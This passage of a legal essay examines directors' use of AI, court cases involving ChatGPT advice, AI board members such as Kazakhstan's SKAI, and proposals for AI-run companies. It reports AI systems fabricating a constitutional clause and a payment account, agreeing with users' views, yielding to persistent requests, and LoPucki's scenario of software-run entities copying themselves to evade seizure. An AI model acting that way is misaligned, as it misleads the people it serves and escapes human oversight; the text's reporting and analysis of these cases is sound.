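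Such a duty would be compatible with Montagnani and Passador's condition, because directors can consult an AI without obeying it. But it could pressure directors to follow the AI. If the takeover failed after the AI had advised against it, the claimant would quote that advice in court. Directors who had followed the AI would find their decision easier to defend. Courts could reduce this pressure by demanding the same quality of reasoning from directors who follow an AI's advice as from those who reject it.

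### ASIC v Bekier

The Federal Court's March 2026 decision in *ASIC v Bekier* was the first in which an Australian court commented on directors' use of AI. ASIC, the corporate regulator, had sued eleven executives and directors of Star Entertainment, a listed casino operator, over the handling of money-laundering and other criminal risks.

Suncity was Star's largest junket, a business that brings high-spending gamblers to casinos. Star's turnover from Suncity reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, failed to deal properly with the risks from Suncity and with a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's anti-money-laundering controls. Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, failed to inform the board properly about Suncity and was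 involved in misleading Star's bank about customers' use of Chinese debit cards for gambling.

The court found that both had breached their duty of care. Two other executives had already admitted breaches. The court dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC decided not to appeal the dismissal. Bekier later received a A$700,000 penalty and a six-year ban from managing companies, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Star Entertainment Group*. According to the penalty judgment, he intends to appeal the findings against him.

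Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the non-executives won because they were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to report serious risks. Their board papers contained some of the relevant information, but it was in appendices or in reports that understated it. Nothing the non-executives read gave them reason to distrust the executives.

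Justice Michael Lee's comments on AI arose from this problem of long board papers. The court's summary, in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), states that directors cannot use the volume of information they receive as an excuse. Boards must control that volume. Technology may help directors understand the material, but it cannot replace human judgment.

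Lee thought it naive to deny that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He objected to the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy. He wanted any use of AI to be "controlled and transparent", and thought it prudent for boards to discuss the matter and adopt a formal policy.

These comments do not bind other courts because the breaches had nothing to do with AI, and Lee did not need to discuss it to decide the case. The court cleared the non-executives and did not hold anyone liable for using an AI summary, although Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, calls the judgment a finding against a casino board. The judgment may also carry less weight abroad. Bell Gully's *Directors’ duties* notes that, unlike Australia, New Zealand has not put the business judgment rule into its company legislation, so its courts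 may not follow Australian decisions on the rule.

The case could still matter for a future duty to use AI. Star's non-executives escaped liability partly because the warnings were hard to find. If an AI could have found them in an appendix within seconds, a later court might expect a careful director to have used it. But a director who read only an AI summary that left out the appendix could not assume the legal protection given to directors who rely on a general counsel.

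### WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber

In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, which the New South Wales Supreme Court decided on 10 July 2026, directors had acted on an AI's advice. Lanmar, a defence consulting firm with about 40 employees, had three directors, who each controlled a third of the shares. In early 2025, two of them, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, became dissatisfied with the work of the third, Drew Landes. They asked ChatGPT how to deal with him.

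ChatGPT produced a plan called "HR problem resolution". Cole and Cooper write in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* that the plan treated Landes as an employee, although he was a director and controlled a shareholder. The plan involved diverting business to companies that excluded him, which could have breached the other directors' duties, and ended with him becoming a passive shareholder. Neely adds that ChatGPT cited a clause in the company's constitution that did not exist.

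Over the following months, Drebber and O'Connor hired staff without Landes, excluded him from a large naval tender, demanded that he hand over the company's finances, and told its bankers not to speak to him. They also stopped the dividends the owners had expected.

Justice Black found this conduct oppressive, which in Australian law means commercially unfair to a shareholder. Excluding Landes was oppressive because the others had not made a reasonable offer for his company's shares. Their later offers would have required him to resign and give up the shares immediately but wait at least 18 months for full payment. The judge rejected both sides' valuations, so he could not order the others to buy the shares at a fair price. Instead, he appointed a receiver to sell all the shares in Lanmar on the open market, which meant Drebber and O'Connor also stood to lose control of the company.

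The judge remarked that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser". But the case is about unfairness to a shareholder, and the court did not decide whether using ChatGPT breached the duty of care. The result would probably have been the same if a human consultant had written the plan. The judgment also comes from a court of first instance and concerns a small private company run by its three owners.

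The case shows a weakness in the idea that directors need only check whether an AI's answer is plausible. Drebber and O'Connor may have believed that Landes was underperforming, and a performance plan could have seemed sensible to them. ChatGPT had misclassified the problem, and it took legal knowledge to notice that. On a legal question with serious consequences, the practical check is to ask a lawyer.

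### The Krafton litigation

*Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, a Delaware judgment from March 2026, decided a dispute over a sale contract and gives little guidance on what directors may delegate. It has become a popular example of bad AI advice, but it is relevant here because of what happened to the chief executive's conversations with ChatGPT.

The South Korean games publisher Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for US$500 million and agreed to pay up to US$250 million more, depending on later results. QLS Proctor's *The price of ‘free’ legal advice* (2026) describes how Krafton then dismissed the studio's leaders. Internal forecasts had suggested that a new game would trigger the extra payment. Krafton's lawyers warned the chief executive that dismissing key employees for cause would not remove the obligation to pay and could lead to a lawsuit. He turned to ChatGPT and, according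 to Bell, followed almost all its recommendations.

The court held that Krafton had breached the contract by dismissing the leaders without valid cause and improperly taking control of the studio. The chief executive had deleted his chat logs, but the court still had evidence of ChatGPT's answers. Legal privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, did not cover them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026), the ChatGPT session helped show that Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext.

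A director who behaved the same way would also struggle to rely on the business judgment rule. Someone who rejects a lawyer's warning and then looks for an adviser who will support the plan is not trying to become better informed. AI makes such support easier to find because models' answers tend to match their users' views.

### Who is liable when AI advice is wrong

Suppose the AI in the takeover misread the rival's leases and overvalued the rival by €80 million. The chain bears the loss unless it can recover the money from someone else.

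The business judgment rule would probably protect the directors from liability if they had chosen a suitable system, had someone test the valuation and considered what an error would cost. If they had approved the price without reading the analysis, the chain could claim that they had breached their duty of care. It would still have to show that the breach caused the loss, which might be difficult if a careful reader would also have missed the error.

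Directors' liability can also differ within one board. If the finance director knew that the AI misread leases and did not tell her colleagues, she could be liable while they were not, much as Star's executives were liable and its non-executives were not. Her colleagues could also be liable if they had reason to be suspicious, for example if the AI's report listed 40 shops in a town where they knew the rival had four.

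An investment bank that used AI to prepare the valuation would remain responsible to the chain for the quality of its advice, subject to any limits in the contract. A claim against the AI's supplier would depend largely on what the supplier had promised. Bell asks whether a supplier could also be liable as an accessory to a director's breach of duty, but leaves the question open.

If the decision harms outsiders, they usually bring their claim against the company first. For example, a store manager who lost her job because of a discriminatory ranking would normally sue the chain. The chain might then try to recover its loss from the directors who approved the ranking without checking it. The business judgment rule would give them little protection, because directors have no discretion over whether the company complies with discrimination law.

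### What directors should record

Board records should show how the directors used the AI and why they reached their own decision. Mondaq's *The art and science of company minutes* explains that courts examine what information directors had, what questions they asked and how far they challenged management. Neely proposes that a stranger who reads the minutes should be able to tell the AI's analysis from the directors' reasoning.

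Managers often use AI when preparing papers for the board. Bell suggests a policy that requires them to disclose whether they used it, how they obtained and verified the information, and whether they consider that information reliable. For an important decision, the company should also keep the main prompts and outputs and record the system's version, because a later version may answer the same question differently.

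Minutes normally need only the key points and the broad reasons for a decision. Bell warns that recordings and full transcripts can discourage frank discussion and that litigants may obtain them. If an AI drafts the minutes, someone who attended the meeting should correct the draft before the board approves it.

A company may routinely delete AI transcripts, but it must stop when litigation becomes likely. The American law firm Skadden (2026) explains that the duty to preserve evidence then covers AI-generated minutes, transcripts and summaries. Directors who use private accounts make preservation harder, because the company may not know the records exist.

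For the €900 million bid, the minutes could record that the AI predicted savings of €300 million and that the finance director compared this figure with the results of two earlier takeovers. They could also record that the chain would break even with savings of €200 million, that one director doubted it would save even that much, and why the majority still decided to bid.

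## What happened when companies brought AI onto their boards

Since 2014, several organisations have announced that they have added an AI system to their board or management. Most of these systems only give advice, whatever their title. Even where an organisation said its system had a vote, human directors could outvote it and people controlled what it worked on.

### Appointments from 2014 to 2024

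The Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures was the first company to put an AI on its board, according to Fergana News, a Central Asian news site. In May 2014 it gave its program VITAL a vote on investment decisions alongside the human members. VITAL assessed biotech companies against more than 50 risk factors.

The firm's managing partner later described VITAL as an observer and said the board had agreed not to invest without its support. This gave VITAL more influence than an ordinary vote would have, because it could block an investment that every human director favoured. But the directors had imposed the rule on themselves and could drop it at any time. Bana and Julka write that VITAL helped steer the firm away from financial collapse, but they cite a 2017 press article rather than a comparison with the investments the firm would have made without the program.

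Later appointments mostly avoided giving AI a vote on the board itself.

| Year | System and organisation | Announced role | Position in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Alicia T, Tieto (Finnish IT company) | Member of a new data division's leadership team, with a vote | Outside the company's board, so its vote counted only within the team |
| 2022 | Tang Yu, NetDragon (Chinese games company) | Rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | An executive title, not a board seat |
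| 2024 | Aiden Insight, International Holding Company (Abu Dhabi investment company) | Board observer | Analysis during meetings, without a vote |
| 2024 | Alice Ing, Real Estate Institute of New South Wales | Virtual adviser to the board | Advice based on property data |
| 2024 | A humanoid robot, Realbotix (American robot maker) | Adviser to the board | Advice |

Aiden Insight has the clearest legal position because International Holding Company (IHC) created a separate post of AI observer for it, which avoided the question of whether software can be a director. According to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), Aiden follows the live discussion, identifies the main themes and offers analysis and proposals. The directors can ignore all of it. In 2025 IHC introduced a version that runs on its own infrastructure, with a live news feed and tools for looking up financial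 figures and analysing the company's whole portfolio. Fergana News describes these new functions but doesn't mention any added powers.

### SKAI's appointment and training

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further. It is the holding company for much of the country's energy, transport and communications industry. The government is its only shareholder and elects the board, which the prime minister chairs.

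On 26 September 2025 the government elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the fund's board. A presidential aide had left the day before, freeing a seat. Samruk-Kazyna announced the appointment on 2 October in *First in the Region* (2025), which calls SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said that technology and people were "starting to make decisions together".

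SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. According to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), an account on the prime minister's website, the fund uploaded all board documents since 2008 and trained SKAI on them. SKAI also uses the fund's internal rules and Kazakh legislation. The account does not make clear whether the fund changed the model or gave it an archive to search. The difference matters to a director checking an answer, because a system that searches an archive can cite the document it used.

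Past board decisions may also be poor examples for an AI system to learn from. In December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that people had come to associate the fund with excessive bureaucracy, inefficiency and corruption, and criticised ineffective boards of directors. A system trained on 17 years of these boards' decisions might recommend what they would have approved, much as Amazon's recruitment program learned to prefer men.

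SKAI runs in a closed network on Kazakhtelecom's supercomputer, so the fund's data stay in Kazakhstan. But the fund owns shares in Kazakhtelecom, and its rules bar directors from voting on matters in which they have a conflict of interest. If the board voted on an investment in Kazakhtelecom, SKAI would be voting on a decision that would benefit the company hosting it.

### The first meetings

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in mid-October 2025. The board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. SKAI supplied figures on purchases from Kazakh producers, which had reached 721 billion tenge (about $1.3 billion), up 75% from 411 billion in the same period of 2024. SKAI also forecast that the fund would greatly exceed its purchasing plan for the year because of a large order for locomotives.

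The growth rate is correct, but another comparison in the government's account looks wrong. It gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers in 2024. The number of contracts would have risen more than seventeenfold while the number of suppliers fell. There would also have been fewer contracts than suppliers in 2024, which is possible only if some contracts covered several suppliers. The press office, rather than SKAI, may have mistyped a figure. Still, a careful director would have questioned it, and the account mentions directors' questions about investment projects but none about this figure.

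Supplying such figures is an assistant's work. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Zhakupov also said SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The fund's annual report gives attendance but not individual votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether SKAI ever disagreed with anyone.

SKAI's vote could be decisive if the human directors were evenly divided, although the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that it was not decisive because SKAI had only one vote. The board had six human members when SKAI joined, and it decides by simple majority, so a 3–3 split would have left the decision to SKAI. If a court then disregarded SKAI's vote, the proposal would fail.

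### Who casts SKAI's vote

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the 2025 annual report, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. SKAI first appeared nearly three weeks after its election, so the missed meeting may have taken place before the system was ready.

The board held 21 meetings in 2025, five in person and 16 by absentee ballot. SKAI must therefore have voted by ballot at least once, and someone had to fill in the ballot.

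Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, asked in December 2025 who would sign SKAI's ballot. Under Kazakh company law, directors may not delegate their functions, and an absentee vote is valid only if enough ballots arrive on time. Ospanov warns that SKAI's reliance on people could count as delegation, since they upload its documents, set up its participation in meetings and might sign its ballots. The ban assumes that a director could do the work personally, but SKAI cannot return a ballot without someone's help.

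Control over the system's instructions matters even more. Polovinko said that people would set SKAI's prompts and that the public would never learn how they had worded them. For example, asking SKAI for the main risks of a bond issue will produce a different analysis from asking it how the bonds support the government's development plan, so the person who writes the prompt can influence the vote without attending the meeting.

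This makes it hard to justify calling the digital board member "independent", because independent directors are supposed to check management without relying on it. The Samruk-Kazyna fund's Russian-language annual report, *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, uses the name SKAI for both the digital member and a wider system of AI assistants covering areas such as procurement, finance and risk management. If the same employees maintain both, the digital member depends on the people it is meant to supervise.

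The fund has changed how it describes SKAI. According to Ospanov, it told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange in 2025 that SKAI was an independent director. The *Board of Directors* section of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 sustainability report calls SKAI a member and names four people as the independent directors. SKAI does not sit on the audit committee, which is open only to independent directors, or on the committee for nominations and pay. These committees examine many matters in detail before the board votes, so SKAI's formal role leaves out much of a director's work.

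### The dispute over SKAI's legality

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be board members. When the country's association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund relied on a separate law about Samruk-Kazyna, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder.

Ospanov finds this answer weak. The special law determines who elects the directors but not who is eligible, and general company law still applies wherever the special law has no rule of its own. If the power to elect directors also removed the eligibility rules, the government could put another company on the board, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow. Ospanov concludes that the law does not provide for AI directors. However, he focuses on the risk to the board's decisions and does not directly challenge the government's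 decision to appoint SKAI.

Birchall reports that the financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. SKAI nevertheless remained on the board.

One reason may be that few people are in a position to sue. Ospanov explains that directors can challenge an unlawful board decision if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision. Shareholders can do so if the decision also harms their interests or the company's. But the fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI and whose prime minister chairs the board. A challenge would probably have to come from a director who had fallen out with the others.

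SKAI's role still matters to investors because the board decides on bond issues, large borrowings and the purchase or sale of major shareholdings. If a court annulled one of these decisions, the fund's business partners could lose money even though they had no say in SKAI's appointment. Ospanov advises them to ask for written assurances of compensation if a decision fails because SKAI took part.

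### From board member to pilot

In 2026 Kazakhstan's national railway company, which the fund owns, prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. In the draft listing document, the chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis" and says the government appointed it to improve transparency and the quality of decisions.

This description is more cautious than the one in the 2025 announcement. "Additional" suggests that the board would be complete without SKAI, and "pilot" suggests that the government could end the experiment. The legal problem remains, because the provisions that Ospanov discusses contain no exception for temporary or additional members. Other official documents still describe SKAI as an ordinary director. A stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), lists it among the board's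 eight "people".

The fund's website still listed SKAI as a member in late August 2026. An Al Jazeera report the following month, reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post as *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), described how SKAI joins the human directors, all of them men, at meetings as a smiling young woman on a screen, in a jacket with Kazakh patterns.

*Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the government replaced Zhakupov with Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, on 1 December 2026. President Tokayev called for reform of the fund, which has $96 billion in assets, and gave the government one month to prepare measures. He also wants the fund's companies to lead in adopting new technology, including AI.

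The departure of the chief executive who had promoted SKAI does not in itself affect SKAI's seat, because the government elects and removes the directors. By early December the government had not announced whether it would keep or remove SKAI, so SKAI appears to remain on the board as a pilot.

Outside observers have had little evidence for judging the experiment. IT specialists told Fergana News in 2025 that it was a publicity stunt, though one thought the system could be useful if the fund organised its data well. The fund could help them judge by publishing how SKAI voted, what reasons it gave and whether its forecasts proved correct. It could also compare SKAI's recommendations with what the human directors had intended to do before seeing them.

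### Support without a seat

In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. According to Birchall, who cites *The Times*, executives and directors use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before important meetings and reduce human bias. Bana and Julka describe it as a pilot. The agent is not a director and has no vote, so Lloyds avoids the legal problems that SKAI created.

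Other boards use AI in similar ways. Diligent, which sells software for board meetings, told Birchall that its clients want AI specialists on subjects such as the Middle East or sustainability. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor. At a company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal. AI suits this role because being unpopular has no effect on it, while a human director who opposed every deal might soon irritate the others.

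An AI without a seat can still influence a board's decision. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, says some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's role. If directors split 3–3 agree to do whatever the AI recommends, it in effect has the casting vote, as SKAI would have had in the same situation. The directors' decision is formally valid, but they may have abdicated their responsibility for it.

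The choice of system also matters. A chief executive told Diligent's head that he would "immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI", and asked whether it could cost half as much as a director. He was partly joking and wanted to make his directors nervous, but his remark fits a warning Hickman and Petrin cite, that managers may choose AI that serves their own interests.

Not every company that sells these products wants AI to vote. Pippa Begg, who runs the board software company Board Intelligence, expects that AI will one day interrupt meetings to warn directors that they may be making a mistake, but she calls giving it a formal legal vote "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn of the recruitment firm Odgers knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but says this is still very uncommon.

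### Surveys of board use

Much of the survey evidence comes from companies that sell AI, software or advice to boards. Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance directors in 2026. Of the directors, 49% said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep making as AI improves. This does not show that 49% of boards have delegated anything to AI or plan to.

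*How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026), a World Economic Forum article by a senior manager at Board Intelligence, cites this survey as evidence that boards already face a practical question about dividing work with AI. It also cites July 2026 research by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised AI use in board activities. Most lacked board-specific AI policies or practices. The article gives no sample size for either result.

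Despite the Deloitte finding, directors at those companies may use AI privately, as Justice Lee suspected in the Star Entertainment case. A company that has not approved a tool may also not know which one its directors use.

Other figures concern executives or companies more broadly. Bana and Julka cite a study by the business software company SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends, but they do not give the study's sample. They also report that more than three-quarters of companies had deployed AI in at least one part of the business. That figure comes from research published in October 2023 by Alteryx, which sells data analysis software. It is now out of date, and it describes companies' operations rather than their boards.

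The SAP figure measures confidence in AI advice, not whether executives can recognise a bad recommendation.

### Tests of AI on executives' work

Tests can provide better evidence than surveys, but most cover executives' work or running a small business. Much of a board's job is supervising executives, which these tests don't cover.

The Austrian clothing and shoe company Giesswein let researchers bring AI into its executive meetings. According to Bana and Julka, the AI prompted executives to consider alternatives they might have missed. Its main benefit came from interrupting familiar patterns of thinking and slowing the discussion enough for people to reflect, rather than from the answers it produced. The researchers also found that this benefit depended on executives questioning the output and putting it in context.

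The result supports using AI to challenge a proposal, but it comes from one company and concerns the quality of discussion. It does not show that the executives made better decisions or that the company earned more as a result. The study also did not test whether an AI could supervise the executives, because they were the ones using it.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge had 344 people, a mix of students and senior bank executives, run a simulated car company. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game. In each round, the player set prices and made other decisions, trying to raise the company's market value without being dismissed by a virtual board.

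GPT-4o outperformed the best human players on most measures, including profit. But the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students, because GPT-4o had pursued growth so aggressively that it was unprepared for a sudden market collapse. The executives made a similar mistake. The students who lasted longer had kept more room to adapt.

The game tested strategy under rules its designers wrote, with market value as the main goal. It did not test the choice of what a company should aim for, which Mozzarelli and Schneider see as the main difference between strategic and routine decisions. Players acted as chief executive and the software simulated the board, so the game also did not test whether an AI could judge when to dismiss a chief executive.

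In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real business, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system, while people stocked the shelves.

The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and told customers to pay into an account it had invented. These are basic commercial errors, but some resemble errors a director could make. A manager seeking approval for a project may be as persistent as an employee seeking a discount, and a director has to be able to refuse.

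Later in 2025 Anthropic repeated the trial with newer models and better tools, and added a second AI as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Most of the weekly losses disappeared, but the AI chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two systems were also ready to agree to a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that American law prohibits onion futures.

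The second trial is closer to a board's work because one AI system had to supervise another. The result suggests that an AI supervisor may share the weaknesses of the AI it supervises, especially if both use similar models. AI models have improved considerably since then, so a current model might run the shop well. That would still not show that an AI could do a director's job, because the shop had no outside shareholders, and people at Anthropic and Andon Labs could step in whenever something went wrong.

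## Proposals to let AI serve as a director

Kazakhstan's government put SKAI on a board without changing the rule that directors must be natural persons. Lawmakers could give AI clearer authority by allowing it on ordinary boards, making AI systems legal persons, or creating a type of company for AI managers. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argues that founders don't need a new law, because existing company forms let software run a business.

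### Li's artificial fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone who must act in another's interest, as directors must for their company. In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li (2024) proposes that AI systems take on this role as independent outside directors and urges Delaware's policymakers to allow it.

The proposal responds to an old problem with human boards, which is that outside directors are supposed to check the executives but may owe them their seats. Li considers term limits, external audits and wider disclosure inadequate remedies. In 2014 the legal scholars Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson suggested that companies hire a firm, a "board service provider", to do the board's work. Li builds on their idea but thinks it left the independence problem unsolved, partly because the people in such a firm would have their own biases.

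*Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) summarises the legal changes needed for AI to serve as a director. The law would no longer require every director to be a natural person, although each board would still need a certain number of humans. Legislation would also cover AI directors' terms, voting rights and contract renewals. AI would hold only a minority of the seats and, as Li puts it, work "between a human fiduciary and a tool".

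A minority of AI directors can still decide a close vote. If the supermarket chain had five human directors and two AI directors, and the humans voted 3–2 for a takeover, two AI votes against it would defeat the bid 4–3.

Li would give AI directors duties of care and loyalty similar to those of human directors. The duty of care would cover the quality and sources of the training data, the care taken by its suppliers, and how the company selects and evaluates the system. The AI's decisions would also have to meet established standards of conduct. The duty of loyalty would require impartial programmers, data from a range of sources, and protection of the company's secrets.

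Many of these duties therefore concern what people do before the AI starts serving as a director. If the AI approved a bad takeover because its supplier had trained it mostly on successful ones, the AI would have breached the duty even though the supplier made the mistake.

Li would let shareholders sue the AI director. That right has little value by itself, since the AI could lose and have no money to pay them. If the chain had to pay for the AI, the shareholders would be funding their own compensation. The law would need to make someone else pay, such as the supplier or an insurer.

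Li also considers the risk of a "super director" whose opinion dominates the discussion, and suggests transparency and clear guidelines as safeguards. Heminway would not propose an AI colleague to the boards on which she serves, because too many questions are still open. But she asks how different Li's AI directors are from the public AI tools that directors already rely on. The main legal difference is that an AI director would have a vote, though this may matter little in practice if human directors usually follow the tool.

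### Electronic personality

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Parliament was concerned that a robot that learned from experience could cause harm nobody had foreseen, leaving the victim with no one to sue. It listed the new status as one option alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The proposal did not address whether robots could serve as company directors.

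More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to electronic personality in an open letter in 2018. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because companies have human beings behind them. Other critics feared that manufacturers would use electronic personality to avoid liability.

Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when a resolution on civil liability stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Parliament reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so the law can hold that person liable. It proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. Neither resolution was binding, and the EU has not adopted either plan.

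The later position is better for victims. Suppose a robot causes €5 million of damage, its operator is worth €50 million, and the law makes the robot an electronic person with a fund of €1 million. If only the robot is liable, the victims lose €4 million that the operator could have paid. If the operator is still liable as well, the victims can recover everything, but they could also have done so if the robot were not an electronic person.

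The idea still has supporters. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) argues for limited legal personality for AI because existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute some actions of autonomous systems to a developer, operator or user. The argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious. However, strict liability can close much of this gap, because victims do not have to prove who was at fault.

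Electronic personality would also do little for an AI that wanted a board seat in Germany or Delaware, where even companies cannot be directors.

### Bayern's memberless company

Bayern's route uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners are called members. They can organise its management largely as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested an LLC without any members as a legal structure for autonomous software. It would work as follows:

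1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to act on the outputs of a particular program.
3. The founder transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The LLC, not the program, is the legal person. The LLC owns the program, but the program determines what the LLC does. Bitcoin made the plan more practical because it let software hold and spend money without a bank.

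The second step depends on contract law. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argues that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm produces. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge Blog, 2021), he gives the example of a colleague who was due a pay rise through a bulk computer process. The rise was binding even though perhaps no human knew the exact amount.

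The fourth step is the most doubtful. Under the uniform act that many states use as the basis for their LLC law, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Other states have different rules, so Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* describes the technique as one for "certain U.S. states".

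A founder could avoid the problem by keeping members who have no practical power. Bayern (2019) asks whether a memberless LLC really differs from one with thousands of members who may act only unanimously. Those members would technically own the company but could almost never agree to overrule the program.

### Whether the gap will stay open

One objection is that courts would refuse to recognise such a company. They might find it too unlike anything the law has dealt with, fear that robots will take over, or hold that law exists to promote human rights. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues against each of these reasons. His case is strongest where a statute clearly permits each step, and weaker at the fourth step, where a judge could read the 90-day rule as mandatory.

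LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works but considers it dangerous. LoPucki uses "algorithmic entity" to mean a legal entity without a human controller. Through such an entity, an algorithm could own property, make contracts, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. It could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

LoPucki expects such entities to be most successful in crime, because they are harder to catch than people and impossible to punish. The threat of prison does not deter an algorithm, which can copy itself before the police seize its computer. A company would also give it an identity under which it could trade without revealing that it was software.

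Company registries would struggle to stop this. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller. A 2021 federal law was meant to reveal companies' real owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it. Even the UK's stricter identity checks cannot show whether a director is following a program's instructions.

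LoPucki also doubts that legislatures would act. American states compete for companies' registration fees, and a company can move to a state with looser rules. Bayern adds that if one state allows autonomous companies, they can probably operate in the others, because American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

Recent American state laws against AI personality would not stop Bayern's method, since the LLC is already a legal person. Ohio's bill would be more effective because it would bar AI from acting as a manager of any legal entity, but it would not cover LLCs formed elsewhere unless Ohio could apply its ban to them. Still, LoPucki's conclusion that regulation is "virtually impossible" seems too strong, because governments can also require banks, payment companies and large suppliers to identify a responsible human before they deal with a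 company.

### Self-driving companies

In 2020 the Oxford law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller examined what they called self-driving corporations. They thought software might first run subsidiaries with a limited business. A supermarket chain, for instance, could set up a company that rents out delivery vans and let software set prices, buy vehicles and deal with customers.

Armour and Eidenmüller argued that company law would then have to shift its emphasis from directors' duties to regulating in advance the goals that people give software. Directors' duties work on people because people can feel bound by them or fear a lawsuit, whereas software pursues the goal it is given.

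Suppose skipping safety checks would save the van company €2 million, and the authorities would fine it €10 million but detect only one violation in ten, making the expected fine €1 million. Software that only maximised expected profit would skip the checks, while a human director might refuse because of the danger to customers or to her own career. Raising the fine would help, as would a rule that the software must obey safety law whatever the expected profit.

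In a 2019 article on corporate management in the age of AI, Petrin expected AI first to support human managers and later to replace them. A single system could then do the work of both the board and the executives, an arrangement he called fused management.

Fusion would remove a cost, but it would also remove a safeguard, because a system that both prepared and reviewed decisions would be checking its own work. If it misread a takeover target's leases when preparing a bid, it could easily misread them again when reviewing the bid. The company could use two different systems, but models with similar training may make the same mistake.

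### Delaware's draft AI company

Delaware has the most developed plan for a company run by AI. In late 2025, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was working on a regulatory sandbox, or supervised trial, for AI agents in corporate governance. In June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), proposed creating the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

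An AIC would have an AI agent as its manager instead of a board. The agent would run the business, and the company could own property and go to court in its own name. The draft treats the AI as a "person" only in its role as manager. Delaware's ordinary corporations would still need human directors.

The main rules are as follows:

- Each AIC has exactly one owner, called the member. In the sandbox, the member must be a Delaware entity, not an individual.
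- The member must put in enough cash at the start and add capital when necessary.
- The AI must document each of its actions in a signed record.
- A committee chaired by Delaware's Secretary of State decides which projects to admit. Nobody can appeal its decisions.
- Each test lasts up to 24 months, and the whole programme ends after 30.
- The AIC may deal only with organisations, to which it must first disclose that the test is temporary and that Delaware does not endorse it.
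- The Secretary of State can suspend a test at once and order the company dissolved.

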